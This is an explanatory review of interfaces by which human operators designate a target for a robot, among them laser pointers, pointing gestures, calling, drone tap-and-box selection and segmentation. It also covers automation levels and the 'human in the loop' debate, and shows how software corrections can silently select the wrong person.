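# How people designate targets for robots: interfaces that leave the choice to a human operator

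## What does it mean for a person to choose a robot's target?

In target designation, a person tells a robot which particular person or object, called the target, to follow, watch or fetch. The operator is the person entitled to make, change and end that choice. In robotics, the word "target" does not imply a weapon. If a cart follows a warehouse worker, for example, the worker is its target.

Most of the research concerns robots that help people. In *Human following and guidance by autonomous mobile robots*, Eirale, Martini and Chiaberge (2025) reviewed 192 works and grouped the uses under healthcare, personal assistance, logistics and tour guiding. *Follow-Bench* (2025), a simulated test of motion planning for person-following robots, adds security patrols and eldercare. Camera drones keep a cyclist in the frame, and biologists can use them to follow a single animal in a herd. There are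 also police robots and weapons. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch expects weapons that select their own targets to be used in law enforcement as well as in war.

The relationship between operator and target differs considerably across these uses. Someone who beckons a robot to follow is both operator and target. A person whom a guard selects on a screen may not know they have been selected, and an animal certainly doesn't. A weapon harms its target whether the operator chose correctly or by mistake.

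### A guard, a lobby and a patrol robot

A guard watches the lobby of an office building on a screen, through a patrol robot's camera. Six people are in view, two of them in grey coats. One of those two, at the reception desk, is a visitor who needs an escort to a meeting room at the other end of the building. The guard taps the visitor's image, and an outline appears around it. The guard sees that the outline is around the right person, and the robot sets off beside the visitor. At the meeting-room door, the guard presses a button and the robot returns to its patrol.

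That short episode has six steps, and either the guard or a machine could do each of them:

1. Find the candidates. The guard looks over the picture, or a detection program draws a box around everybody in it.
2. Choose one. The guard taps a person, or a program applies a rule, such as whoever has waited longest at the desk.
3. Confirm that the robot has the person the guard had in mind. The guard checks the outline, or software compares the outlined face with the photograph on the visitor's pass.
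4. Track. The guard could keep a cursor on the visitor by hand, though software nearly always does this.
5. Act. The guard drives the robot with a joystick, or the robot plans its own way through the lobby.
6. Release. The guard ends the job with a button, or a program ends it at the meeting-room door.

From the moment tracking starts until release, the robot has a lock on the visitor.

Real systems divide the steps unevenly between person and software. The powered wheelchair in *Towards Real-World Applications with an Autonomous Powered Wheelchair* (2026) waits for a "follow me" gesture and then locks onto the person who made it. Software does the rest, projecting the position of the person's pelvis onto the floor and steering for a point 1.25 metres short of it. The target does a little more in *Robotic Contextual Awareness for Human-Robot Collaboration and Environmental Understanding*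 (2026). The robot stands still until it receives a command to follow, and the target can then halt it with a "wait" gesture and restart it with a "follow" gesture. If it stops receiving the target's position, it automatically searches by turning on the spot towards where the target last was, for at most one full turn.

Much of the literature starts after the target has been chosen. In *Follow-Bench 2.0* (2026), a three-dimensional successor to the earlier test, each run begins with a box already drawn around the target in the first camera frame. The robot fails if it hits something, loses the target for long, or does not get back near the target by the end. Eirale and colleagues sort the field into perception, tracking, planning, control and interaction, with no separate category for choosing the target. Choosing falls partly under perception, which identifies the target, and partly under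 interaction, which takes in commands. A buyer therefore cannot learn from a good score on a following test whether the guard can get the box around the right person in a grey coat.

### Designation, nomination and autonomous selection

Three terms describe how a robot can get a target. Designation, as above, is the operator's act of marking one particular person or object. A nomination is a machine's proposal of a target, which a person may accept or reject. In autonomous target selection, the machine picks a target and acts on it without a person confirming the choice.

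Some autonomous target selection is harmless. *Following Is All You Need* (2025) describes a robot that gets through crowds by picking people to walk behind on the way to its own destination. No operator tells it whom to follow, but the choice matters little because the robot only needs to reach its destination, and one person may be as good to follow as another.

*UnrealZoo* (2024), a collection of photo-realistic virtual worlds for testing robot software, includes the sentence "The first person in your view is your target" in its written instructions to a tracking program. A person wrote that rule, but the target is whoever is in front of the camera at the start. In the lobby, that might be the visitor, the receptionist or a courier. By the definitions above, this is autonomous selection, because no person chooses or confirms the target at the moment when one individual becomes it. Even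 a very simple program can meet that condition, without weighing or judging anything.

### Five rungs between the person and the machine

People build or propose several arrangements that fall between a guard who picks the target unaided and a robot that picks it alone. The table ranks them in five levels, and its last column gives the matching levels on an older ten-level scale of automation.

| Rung | Who does what | In the lobby | Ten-level scale |
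|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person picks unaided | The guard taps a visitor on a plain video picture | 1 |
| 2 | The machine highlights candidates and the person picks | Boxes appear around all six people, or only the two in grey coats, and the guard taps one | 2–3 |
| 3 | The machine proposes one and the person confirms | One box appears, and the robot stays where it is until the guard presses "yes" | 4–5 |
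| 4 | The machine selects and the person may veto | The robot will set off in ten seconds unless the guard presses "no" | 6 |
| 5 | The machine selects alone | The robot sets off, and the guard may or may not get a notice | 7–10 |

The guard designates the target on rungs 1 and 2. On rung 3 the machine nominates a target and the guard completes the designation by saying "yes". Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice against one's own evidence, can make that "yes" less of a real choice. Rungs 4 and 5 are both autonomous target selection, because a guard who lets ten seconds go by has neither chosen the visitor nor confirmed the machine's choice.

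The ten-level scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of people operating underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers all the options, then a few, then one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto before acting. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting for the person. It always informs the person at level 7, informs them on request at level 8, informs them when its own program calls for it at level 9, and never informs them at level 10. These differences matter less for the choice of a target, so the ladder combines the four levels into one rung. A guard who is notified can still release the visitor, but only after the robot has approached someone.

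A single automation level for a whole robot hides differences between its functions. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, applied the scale separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision. The lobby robot might sit near level 10 for gathering (its detector boxes everybody without asking) and for driving, but at level 2 for deciding whom to accompany. The ladder covers only that decision. Ben Shneiderman (2020) separated the level of automation from the level of human control, arguing that designers should seek a high degree of both. Target designation can combine the two, because automating the tracking and the driving still leaves the choice to the guard, and probably leaves the guard more attention for it.

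The rungs come, with small changes, from the debate about weapons. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, listed five levels, from a human who deliberates about a target before any attack to a program that selects and attacks without human involvement. He called the first level ideal. He thought choosing from a machine's list was acceptable only if the person has the time and attention to deliberate, and he rejected the remaining levels, including approval of a single proposal. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, adopted the list with slight changes but disagreed with Sharkey about how to use it. They would make the two levels with the most human control the default and negotiate exceptions. Human approval of a machine's selection might be enough for objects that planners have already identified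 and mapped, and a human veto might be enough for systems that defend occupied sites or vehicles against incoming rockets. The only level they rule out everywhere is selection by the machine alone.

Their differentiated reading seems the better one to apply to unarmed robots, where the stakes vary even more. A veto is ample control over a drone that films a cyclist at the cyclist's request, but it is much less adequate for a police robot that follows a stranger.

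### In the loop, on the loop

Public debate mostly uses three terms instead of the ladder. A human is "in the loop" if the machine waits for a person to decide, and "on the loop" if the machine proceeds unless a person stops it. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defined robotic weapons in these terms and added "out of the loop" for robots that select targets and use force with no human input. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that official US definitions follow the same division. On the ladder, the guard is in the loop on rungs 1 to 3, on the loop on rung 4, and out of the loop on rung 5.

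The phrase "human in the loop" has several origins. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, finds it in a 1965 review for NASA that divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) distinguishes three later traditions. In aviation, the human is there to prevent unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, to authorise serious actions; and in machine learning, to supply feedback for training. A guard whose taps are used to train next year's software is "in the loop" in the machine-learning sense, whether or not those taps decide anything today.

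Baum and Laux (2026) make the most careful attempt to give the terms clear meanings, in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. They define a person as in the loop of a process if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces a decision by default but the person can intervene to prevent, change or override it. They call the first arrangement a gate and the second a switch. On the ten-level scale, the division between them falls between levels 5 and 6, although the scale presents that step as another small increment. If the guard in the lobby falls asleep, a robot that needs a "yes" stands still all night, while one that needs only the absence of a "no" leaves with somebody.

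The labels can mark a real difference, but they leave out two things. The first is which process the label describes. DiNapoli's example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car's speed and distance without further input from the driver. If the process is driving the car, including switching the system on and off, the driver is in the loop. If it is only the management of speed and distance, the same driver is on the loop. Baum and Laux accept this point, and their definitions always refer to a stated process. The guard is in the loop for choosing the visitor and on the loop for the tracking that follows. If the tracker switches in the corridor from one person in a grey coat to the other, the robot accompanies someone nobody picked, yet a brochure could still truthfully describe the system as having a human in the loop.

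The phrase "person in the loop" also hides how much that person decides. DiNapoli objects that the concept sets no threshold, so someone who understands the situation and shapes the outcome counts the same as someone who presses a button whenever a red light comes on. His military example is C-RAM, a US Army system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies each target, but in a window so short that one former operator described the job as just pressing the button that gives authorisation. Baum and Laux acknowledge that their definition does not solve this problem. They count a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine", and treat whether the person has the information, capacity and authority to use it well as a separate question.

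Ranking by label can even put two arrangements in the wrong order. Suppose a guard on rung 3 confirms two hundred proposals in a shift, spending one second on each, while a guard on rung 4 gets three proposals a day, has a full minute for each, and knows who is expected in the building. The guard on rung 4 very likely decides more, even though that guard is only on the loop and the guard on rung 3 is in it.

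DiNapoli concludes that the US military should stop using the loop to evaluate AI. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) are harsher about its use in advertising and policy, where they think it mainly serves to make systems look safe. They would rather ask who makes the first suggestion, whether the machine acts unless halted or waits for an instruction, what the person can see, when the person can step in, and whether stepping in has any effect. The ladder covers the first two questions. The answers to the others depend on the screen, the time allowed and the number of people in the lobby.

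## How can someone near a robot show it which person or object is meant?

The guard in the lobby chose the visitor on a screen, but someone in the room with the robot doesn't need one because the target is in plain sight. They can shine a laser on it or point at it with a bare hand, and a person who wants to be the target can wave or call out. These methods differ in how far apart two candidates must be for the robot to tell which one is meant. A few centimetres can be enough for bolts on a workbench, while people calling to a robot outdoors need to stand about two metres apart.

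### Marking the target with a laser

Kemp, Anderson and colleagues (2008), in *A Point-and-Click Interface for the Real World*, built a robot that fetches whatever a person illuminates with an ordinary green laser pointer. They intended it for people who cannot easily pick things up, such as a wheelchair user who has dropped a phone. They modeled the interface on the computer mouse, with the user pointing at an object and "clicking" it.

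Finding the spot was harder than it sounds. A green laser dot is vivid to the human eye, but it often overloads the red, green and blue pixels of a colour camera alike and comes out white. Making the camera less sensitive helped on white walls and made detection much worse on dark surfaces. Kemp and colleagues solved the problem mostly with hardware:

1. A monochrome camera, about 1.6 metres above the floor, faces a curved mirror that gives it a view of 280 degrees around the robot. A filter blocks nearly everything except the laser's shade of green. Software takes the brightest pixel above a fixed threshold to be the spot.
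2. A pair of colour cameras on a motorised mount turns towards the spot.
3. Software searches both colour images for a small, bright green patch that moves, since nobody holds a laser perfectly still. The difference between the two images gives the distance. The robot tries this eight times and averages whatever estimates it gets.
4. The robot converts the result into a position relative to its own base, so that it can drive there and reach for the object.

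In the first test, five members of the lab sat beside the robot while a synthetic voice told them which of 12 household objects to click. The objects stood on the floor, a desk and a shelf, between 1.5 and 3 metres away, and each person clicked each one three times. The robot located 178 of 179 clicks, each in under three seconds, with a mean error of 9.75 cm. In the one failure, the beam seems to have missed the object and hit a far wall. The colour cameras turned to the wall, the user's corrected click fell outside their view, and the ten-second limit ran out. The largest errors came from a wine glass (30 cm on average), because the light went through it. A shiny mobile phone reflected the beam, and it was hard to keep the beam on a remote control only 2 cm high.

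Kemp and colleagues dropped one of the original 180 trials because the user had clicked the wrong object. That is reasonable in a test of how well the cameras find a spot, but a measure of how often the robot ends up with the intended target should include the trial, which makes the result 178 out of 180. Better cameras can't fix this kind of error, because a clear signal looks the same whether or not the user has clicked the right object.

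In the second test, one lab member chose among three to six objects scattered on the floor. The robot drove to the right object in all ten trials and picked it up in nine, failing only with a cordless phone.

These were roboticists using their own equipment. Later the same year, Choi, Anderson and colleagues (2008), in *Laser Pointers and a Touch Screen*, tested the approach with eight people it was meant for. Seven had ALS, a disease that progressively takes away the use of the limbs, and one had a related condition. The study compared a hand-held laser, an ear-worn laser aimed by moving the head, and a touch screen showing the view from the robot's camera. The robot, El-E, picked up the object in 127 of 134 trials, and six of the seven failures came from one participant. Selecting an object took about five seconds with either laser and 17 seconds with the screen, largely because users had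 to steer the camera with arrow buttons until the object came into view.

Participants did not all prefer the fastest interface. Three preferred the hand-held laser, two the ear-mounted one and three the touch screen. One participant held the hand-held laser with both hands and both legs, and another could not use it at all. Choi and colleagues could offer the choice with little extra work because all three devices gave the robot a position in space, and the robot ran the same program from there on.

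The average pointing error in this study was between 22 and 30 cm, compared with 10 cm for lab members. The error caused few problems because El-E drove to the estimated position and then scanned for a nearby object. This would work less well on a crowded floor, where the nearest object might be the wrong one. Choi and colleagues left cluttered floors for later research.

A user can also mark a person with a laser. According to Georgia Tech, where the team built El-E, the robot checks for a face near the laser spot and, if it finds one, uses the positions of the face and legs to decide where to hold out the object it is carrying. The risk to people's eyes makes a laser unattractive for picking out strangers in a lobby. Marking a target also doesn't specify what the robot should do. In *Robot Control Interface using Stroke Gestures of Laser Pointer*, Ishii, Zhao and colleagues (2009) had users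 draw shapes with the laser spot, so that one movement could specify both the task and the target. First-time users got used to the final version within ten minutes.

*Extending Affordance Segmentation for Wearable Robots to Multi-Object Images* (Lugani, Montani and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the same idea in a prosthetic hand, with a laser pointer mounted beneath the hand, next to a camera. A muscle signal switches the laser on, the wearer has a few seconds to centre the dot on an object such as a mug, and a neural network then identifies the graspable parts of that object alone. On images of three objects, with dots drawn in by software, the network's labelling was about 90% accurate when the dot was on the target. Accuracy fell to between 80 and 84% without a dot, and to between 54 and 62% with a dot in a random place, so the network follows the dot even when it is in the wrong place.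 Lugani and colleagues have yet to test the system in ordinary use, and they expect trouble from bright surroundings and from transparent or shiny surfaces, which also caused trouble for the 2008 robot.

### Why a bare hand is harder to read

A laser pointer marks a spot on the target's surface, while a pointing arm gives only a ray that starts somewhere on the body. The robot has to work out where the ray runs and which of the things near it the person meant.

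A small error in angle can cause a large miss at a distance. Kemp and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by Nickel and Stiefelhagen in which the line from a person's head to their hand was off target by 14.8 degrees on average. This average excludes the 26% of gestures that the researchers discarded for tracking failures and other reasons. If the target is at distance *d* and the angular error is *θ*, the line misses it by *d* sin *θ*. At 3 metres, an error of 14.8 degrees is a miss of about 0.77 metres.

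Suppose the guard is now standing in the lobby, 3 metres from the two people in grey coats, who are side by side and a metre apart. The robot selects whoever is closer to the ray. From where the guard stands, each person is about 9.5 degrees (arctan(0.5/3)) from the midpoint between them, so an error of 14.8 degrees towards the wrong person would make the robot select that person. The two would have to stand about 1.6 metres apart (2 × 3 × tan 14.8°) for the robot to tolerate an error of that size. The laser's average error of 9.75 cm is less than two degrees at the same distance.

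Some of the pointing error comes from the camera. *Commodifying Pointing in HRI*, a 2019 paper on human-robot interaction (HRI), measured this part separately by comparing a depth camera's estimates of two people's pointing direction with those of a precise motion-capture system. The estimates differed by 0 to 10 degrees, and the difference grew as the people moved away from the camera.

The rest of the error comes from the way people point. *Context Aware Robot Navigation using Interactively Built Semantic Maps* (2017) found that the line from elbow to hand ran on average about 11 degrees to the left of the target and 9 degrees above it. The line from head to hand was only about 2 degrees too far left, but it was more scattered. A robot could subtract a constant bias, but it can't correct scatter that way. In this study, the bias also changed considerably with the position of the target.

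Researchers have not agreed on which line to use as the direction of a pointing gesture. *Real-time Human Finger Pointing Recognition and Estimation for Robot Directives* (2023) compares lines along the forearm, along the index finger, and from the eyes to the finger. It scores each line by its shortest distance from the centre of the target. This distance is |(**g** − **p**) × **v**| / |**v**|, where the line passes through point **p** in direction **v** and the target is centred at **g**. The best line probably depends on the job, since people straighten their arms for distant things and bend their elbows for near ones.

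Pointing works much better within arm's reach. Sassali and Pieters (2025), in *Evaluating Pointing Gestures for Target Selection in Human-Robot Collaboration*, extended the line from shoulder to wrist until it met a tabletop. Because they knew where the table was, they could calculate the point where the line met it. The average error was 3.0 to 3.3 cm with the right hand and 6.4 to 6.7 cm with the left. The robot then selected the known object nearest that point if 15 successive readings lay close together. With four bolts laid out in a square, right-handed selection was reliable when the bolts were at least about 6 cm apart.

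These results all come from one right-handed tester, and one of them shows how a success rate can overstate accuracy. With the left hand, the tester could select two of the four bolts even when the bolts were only 2 cm apart, far less than the average error should have allowed. The left hand overshot, and those two bolts happened to be on the side it overshot towards. The robot chose the correct bolt because there was no other bolt beyond it. A fifth bolt on that side might well have changed the result.

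### Pointing with a display

In *Intuitive Human-Robot Interaction*, Kavousian, Petrovic and Herfs (2026) report the largest recent comparison of pointing lines. Twenty people who had never used the system selected from six objects on a table. Software found the objects in a depth camera's picture, drew a line through the pointing hand and preselected the object closest to that line. Participants confirmed the selection by pinching the thumb and index finger of their other hand.

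Kavousian and colleagues compared a line along the index finger with one from the wrist to the fingertip, which they expected to be steadier because its ends are further apart. For each line, a screen behind the table either showed the camera picture, with the preselected object in green, or did not. Each participant selected every object twice in each of the four conditions.

| Pointing line | Correct with display | Correct without display |
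|---|---|---|
| Along the finger | 93.3% | 90.8% |
| Wrist to fingertip | 91.5% | 82.1% |

The display made a statistically significant difference (p = 0.037). The effect of the choice of line fell just short of significance (p = 0.076) and was in the opposite direction from the one expected from the steadiness argument. The display appears to help more with the wrist line than with the finger line, but this interaction was not significant either (p = 0.162) and may be due to chance. Selection took three to four seconds in every condition, including the time to read which object to choose. Most confusions were between neighbouring objects.

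These are good figures by the standards of the field. Kavousian and colleagues report an accuracy of between 51 and 69% for a pointing system from 2013. Still, about one selection in fifteen was wrong in the best condition, even though the software highlighted its choice in green in front of the participant. Either people pinched without checking the highlight, or the line slipped to a neighbouring target as they pinched. That error rate would be poor for a robot that follows strangers, though it hardly matters for one that hands over bolts.

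An augmented-reality headset can put the display into the scene itself. In *AR Point&Click* (Gu, Croft and Cosgun, 2022), users pointed at a place on the floor and pinched to put a virtual flagpole there, which they could move if it was in the wrong place. Eighteen people sent a robot to six places with the headset, by having it follow them, and by tapping a map on a tablet. With the headset, the robot ended up 13.7 cm from the goal on average, significantly closer than with the tablet but not significantly closer than with following. Twelve of the 18 named the headset as their favourite or joint favourite, even though it did not clearly beat following on any measure. Gu and colleagues suspect a novelty effect, and all but one of the participants already had experience with robots. The study tested only the choice of places, and a 14 cm error that still gets a robot to the right part of a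 room could select the wrong one of two cups.

### Adding words and gaze

People usually speak while they point. If someone says "that cup", the gesture only has to distinguish between the cups on the table. *Take That for Me* (2025) treats pointing as evidence to weigh alongside speech. For each object, the system measures the angle between the line from the user's eye to their wrist and the line from the eye to the object. It converts that angle into a probability, which is highest when the two lines coincide. If the instruction is still ambiguous, the system can ask the user a question. When someone points between two objects, asking is safer than choosing the one slightly nearer the line.

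Newer systems rely more on neural networks to combine gestures with words. *GVT3D* (2026) takes a three-dimensional scan of a room, a pointing gesture and a spoken or written phrase, and returns a box around the object. A small wheeled robot then drives to it. The benchmark has 35,000 examples, made by inserting pointing figures into scans of real rooms. Every example refers to exactly one object, so the benchmark doesn't test what the system does when a person's gesture and words fit two objects equally well.

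General-purpose models often misinterpret pointing. *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models that take both images and text on more than 11,000 pictures, simulated and real, taken from the pointing person's own viewpoint. The models often named an object that was near the hand or stood out in the picture, instead of the one the finger was pointing at. Training on simulated examples improved them a good deal, and models released since spring 2026 may do better without it. *GIVE* (2026) makes the task easier by drawing the finger's ray onto the robot's camera image before the network processes it. It is meant for objects so close together that pointing at one looks almost the same as pointing at another.

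People can also designate a target by looking at it. In *Gaze2Act* (2026), smart glasses track where the wearer is looking to give a humanoid robot its target, and the wearer can switch targets while the robot is moving. This suits people who cannot lift an arm. However, people look at many things they do not want fetched, a problem that a laser button avoids. *RaycastGrasp* (Lin, Sang and Ye, 2025) addresses this with a visual cue in a mixed-reality headset that shows the wearer which object the system has inferred they mean.

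### Leading or pushing the robot instead

To get the robot to a particular place or thing, the person can also take it there. In *Comparison of Interaction Modalities for Mobile Indoor Robot Guidance*, Jevtić, Doisy and colleagues had 24 people from outside robotics guide a robot around a small furnished apartment by pushing it, walking ahead of it, or pointing at the floor where it should go. The robot's motors cancelled most of the friction, so people could push it with a fingertip.

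Pushing took 37 seconds on average, walking ahead 103 and pointing 160. Participants also found pushing the least work and pointing the most. Pushing was significantly more accurate than pointing, but not significantly more accurate than walking ahead. Three of the 24 pointing trials were never completed, compared with two pushing trials and one walking-ahead trial.

Jevtić and colleagues attribute the difference to attention. A person the robot follows only has to walk, whereas a person who points has to keep directing it, sometimes while walking with an arm held out. Geometry probably also contributed. When someone points from 1.2 metres above the floor at a spot 3 metres away, the line to that spot slopes down at only about 22 degrees. If the robot reads the arm's direction as 5 degrees higher than it really is, it places the target almost a metre too far away. The designers knew about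 the inaccuracy and told participants they could point past the goal, then raise their left hand to stop the robot as it passed over the right place.

The result favours following, but pointing is still useful. The person the robot follows is already its target, so the measured time doesn't include choosing the target. People who have a robot because they can't cross a room also can't push it to an object on the far side.

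### Calling the robot over

People can designate themselves more easily than they can point out somebody else, because they can make themselves conspicuous. Pourmehr, Thomas and colleagues built a robot that approaches whoever in a group is facing it and calling to it (*Robust Sensor Fusion for Finding HRI Partners in a Crowd*). A laser scanner finds legs, a camera finds torsos and a set of microphones finds the direction of sounds. The software maps where an interested person might be according to each sensor, then adds the maps together. Sound gets the most weight because people call deliberately, whereas the scanner detects the legs of interested and uninterested people alike. The robot drives towards the highest point on the combined map and updates the map as it goes.

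With eight people in a semicircle 7 metres away, some deliberately arranged as distractions, the software picked the right one in 21 of 24 trials. In another test, five people took turns calling the robot while the others walked about, and it reached the caller in 18 of 20 encounters. When two people stood a metre apart, the robot failed every time, usually stopping between them. It succeeded in three of five trials when they were 1.5 metres apart, and in every trial when they were 2 to 11 metres apart.

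Pourmehr and colleagues then tried it with 34 members of the university community, after explaining how it worked. The robot came to the right person in 85% of trials. In two of the five failures the participants clapped too seldom, and in two others they stopped calling once the robot was on its way. In all four cases the robot went to two bystanders who were chatting to each other. People normally stop calling when someone starts to come over, but this robot did not lock onto the caller and kept heading for whoever seemed most interested at that moment.

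This makes it hard to say how automated the system is. When someone calls the robot, they designate themselves and the robot complies. But when it turned towards the chatting bystanders, who had designated nobody, the same program was selecting a target by itself. The method also lets anyone within earshot call the robot, whether or not they are entitled to, which is fine for an information robot at an airport but much less so for one that carries medicines.

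A deliberate gesture followed by a lock avoids some of this. *Towards Real-World Applications with an Autonomous Powered Wheelchair* adds a hailing gesture to the "follow me" gesture described earlier. In the demonstration, a person about 5 metres away raises one hand above their head, and the empty wheelchair drives to within a metre of them and stops. Bringing both hands to the shoulders ends following. The software recognises these gestures by simple rules about where the hands are. "Follow me" is one hand held close to the shoulder, which is also roughly how people adjust a bag strap. The paper shows the system running under supervision in a laboratory and its corridors, but does not measure how often it responds to the wrong person.

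### What the user can see before the robot acts

Kemp and colleagues counted the visible spot among the laser's main advantages over pointing, because it shows people how well they are aiming. Someone pointing with a bare hand gets no such feedback and has no reason to suspect that their arm is 11 degrees off. But the spot looks the same whether or not the robot has detected it. People can judge that roughly by watching the robot's cameras turn. Each camera has a 40-degree field of view, while two people standing a metre apart at a distance of 3 metres are only about 19 degrees apart. Both would be in view, and someone watching the robot's head might find it hard to tell which of them it had turned to.

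Neither signal shows which object the robot will take when it arrives, because El-E determined that by scanning around the estimated position. A highlight, such as the green one on Kavousian and colleagues' screen, shows the selected object before the user pinches to confirm it. But people have to look at a screen instead of the objects, and some participants said the interaction felt more natural without it. A flag or cue in a headset appears in the scene itself, but only to the wearer, so the visitor in the grey coat would not see it.

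Pourmehr and colleagues used the robot's movement to show which person it had selected. A caller who sees it veer towards somebody else can shout louder. When it arrives, it plays a happy sound, or a sad one before leaving if the person ignores it. This needs no extra equipment and anyone can understand it, but by the time the caller notices a mistake, the robot is already driving towards the wrong person. With objects, noticing a mistake late mostly wastes time. In Choi and colleagues' trials, selecting an object by laser took about five seconds, while the drive and grasp that followed took more than two and a half minutes.

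## How does an operator pick a target on a screen or in words?

An operator in another room sees the target only through the robot's camera. They can mark a spot in the picture or describe the target in words, and software then has to identify which person or object they mean. The software can pick the wrong one even when the operator has marked or described the target correctly.

### Tapping and drawing on a live picture

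A tap gives the software a single point. Dragging a box around the target also gives its rough size, which helps to show whether the operator means a person or the suitcase beside them. A lasso is a freehand loop that fits the target more closely, but drawing one takes longer and is difficult if the target is walking.

Camera drones have made taps and boxes familiar. In DJI's *Mavic Pro User Manual* (2016), the user taps the subject, then taps again to confirm. If the software doesn't recognise the subject by itself, the user drags a box around it. The box turns green during tracking and red if the software could not identify the object. DJI warns against selecting fine objects, such as branches, or transparent ones, such as glass.

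Later DJI drones can find the candidates themselves. According to Droneblog, a setting called Subject Scanning puts a "+" on every available subject, and the user taps one. Users can still draw a box, and DroneDJ lists another method, waving an arm at the drone. On the five-rung ladder, drawing a box on a plain picture is rung 1 and tapping a "+" is rung 2.

After the user selects a subject, the Mini 4 Pro starts in a mode called Spotlight, in which the camera stays on the subject while the user flies the drone. To make the drone follow by itself, the user must choose ActiveTrack and press a green GO button, so someone who has tapped the wrong cyclist can notice before the drone starts following. On the newer Mini 5 Pro, the outline changes to a smaller box with a different icon once the drone has a more accurate lock. DroneXL's *DJI Mini 5 Pro Focus Track User Guide (POI, Spotlight and ActiveTrack)*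 (2025) recommends moving the drone around until the icon appears. The icon indicates how good the lock is, and it would look the same on the wrong cyclist. Tapping an X releases the subject.

### From a rough mark to an exact outline

People draw boxes inaccurately, especially with a thumb on a small screen. A loose or off-centre box includes some of the background, which the tracking software then treats as part of the target. *Spatial Pyramid Context-Aware Moving Object Detection and Tracking for Full Motion Video* (2017) warns that the software soon loses the target as a result. In *Track Anything Rapter(TAR)* (2024), a drone followed its target slightly less well when the user drew a box on live video than when they supplied a picture of the target, probably because the boxes were inaccurate.

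Segmentation models, which divide a picture pixel by pixel into regions that each cover one object, can fix much of this. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, takes a click or a box as a prompt and returns the outline of whatever is there. In *Follow Anything*, Maalouf, Jadhav and colleagues (2023) built SAM into a drone system that could follow objects its designers had not prepared it for. The user clicked one or two pixels on the live video, or drew a box, and SAM supplied the outline. SAM took more than a second per picture on their laptop, so faster software did the tracking.

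A click doesn't specify how much of the image the user means to select. A click on a visitor's chest could mean the coat or the whole person, and software that outlines only the coat may lose track of the visitor when the coat comes off.

Recent models are better, but people still check their output. For *DobotTrack*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) needed outlines of the target in almost 600,000 frames of video from a four-legged robot. A model that reads both text and images found the person who matched a description and drew a box around them, and SAM 3, a later version of SAM, turned the box into an outline. People then reviewed the results and corrected errors from both steps. An operator picking a moving target has a few seconds at most to do the same check.

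### When the picture has already changed

A tap reaches the robot a moment after the camera took the picture. If the whole delay is half a second and the camera is turning at 30 degrees per second, the view shifts by 15 degrees. That is most of the 19-degree gap between the two people in grey coats, seen from 3 metres away, so a tap on one of them can land closer to the other. Even with a still camera, someone walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 75 cm in that time.

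Sending the picture along with the mark avoids most of this. In *On-Board Visual Tracking with Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS)* (2012), the operator selected a model car on a ground computer, which sent that patch of the image to the tracking unit. The unit could then search its current view for the patch instead of relying on outdated coordinates. But the patch measured only 22 by 36 pixels, and a piece of grey coat that small might match either of the two people in the lobby.

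### A correction that picks the neighbour

Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, built a drone for research on attacks against tracking systems. Its software corrects the operator's box before tracking starts:

1. The operator draws a box on live video in a web browser.
2. A detection program finds the people in that same image and puts its own box around each of them. Using the same image keeps the modules in step despite any delay.
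3. For each person, the software calculates the overlap between the two boxes as *intersection over union*: the area the boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0.
4. The tracker receives the box with the highest score and starts following.

Xie and colleagues found that this improved tracking significantly, since it is hard to draw a precise box while the drone is flying. But the highest-scoring candidate isn't always the person the operator meant.

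Suppose the guard wants a visitor at the far end of the lobby and draws a loose box 100 pixels wide and 200 high. The visitor measures 40 by 120 pixels and lies entirely inside the box, for a score of 4,800/20,000, or 0.24. A courier nearer the camera measures 80 by 240 pixels and overlaps the box in a strip 50 pixels wide and 200 high. The courier scores 10,000/29,200, or about 0.34, so the drone follows the courier. The score depends on similarity in size as well as position, which puts small, distant people at a disadvantage. The drone would also follow the courier if the detection program missed the visitor.

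If the correction only tightens the box around the visitor, the choice is still the guard's. If it moves the box to the courier, whom the guard neither marked nor agreed to, this is autonomous target selection by the definitions above, even though nobody designed the system to do it. The guard could fairly be blamed for drawing a careless box around the visitor, but that is still not choosing the courier. An easy remedy is to show the corrected box as a nomination and wait for a second tap, as the Mavic Pro did in 2016.

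### What a click can save

Choosing a target with a click can also save the operator a lot of work afterwards. Kent, Saldanha and Chernova (2017), in *A Comparison of Remote Robot Teleoperation Interfaces for General Object Manipulation*, studied ways for a remote operator to make a robot arm pick things up. In the traditional ring-and-arrow interface, the user turned three virtual rings and adjusted arrows until a virtual gripper was exactly where the real one should go. With point-and-click, as Tech Briefs describes it, the user clicked on an item in the camera image. Software analysed the item's shape, guessing at the side the camera couldn't see, and suggested a few grasps. The user chose one with a second click.

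Georgia Tech's *Point-and-Click Method Makes Robot Grasping Control Less Tedious* (2017) reports that college students completed a task about two minutes faster with point-and-click and made about one mistake per task instead of nearly four. It also mentions an intermediate interface, in which the software limited how much of the gripper's position the user had to set.

The gain presumably came from letting software place the gripper once a click had identified the item. Users of every interface decided for themselves what to pick up, so the result doesn't show that clicking is better than other ways of choosing an object.

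Some systems let the operator choose a target without clicking on it. In *A Probabilistic Shared-Control Framework for Mobile Robots*, Gholami, Ruiz Garate and colleagues had software infer the destination from how a person steered. The software compared the robot's recent heading with the direction of each object its laser scanner had found. When one object fitted well enough and the robot was moving towards it at a reasonable speed, the user could let go of the controls and the robot drove there by itself. Touching the controls stopped it at once. Because letting go counts as accepting the target, a user who puts the controller down for some other reason accepts it too.

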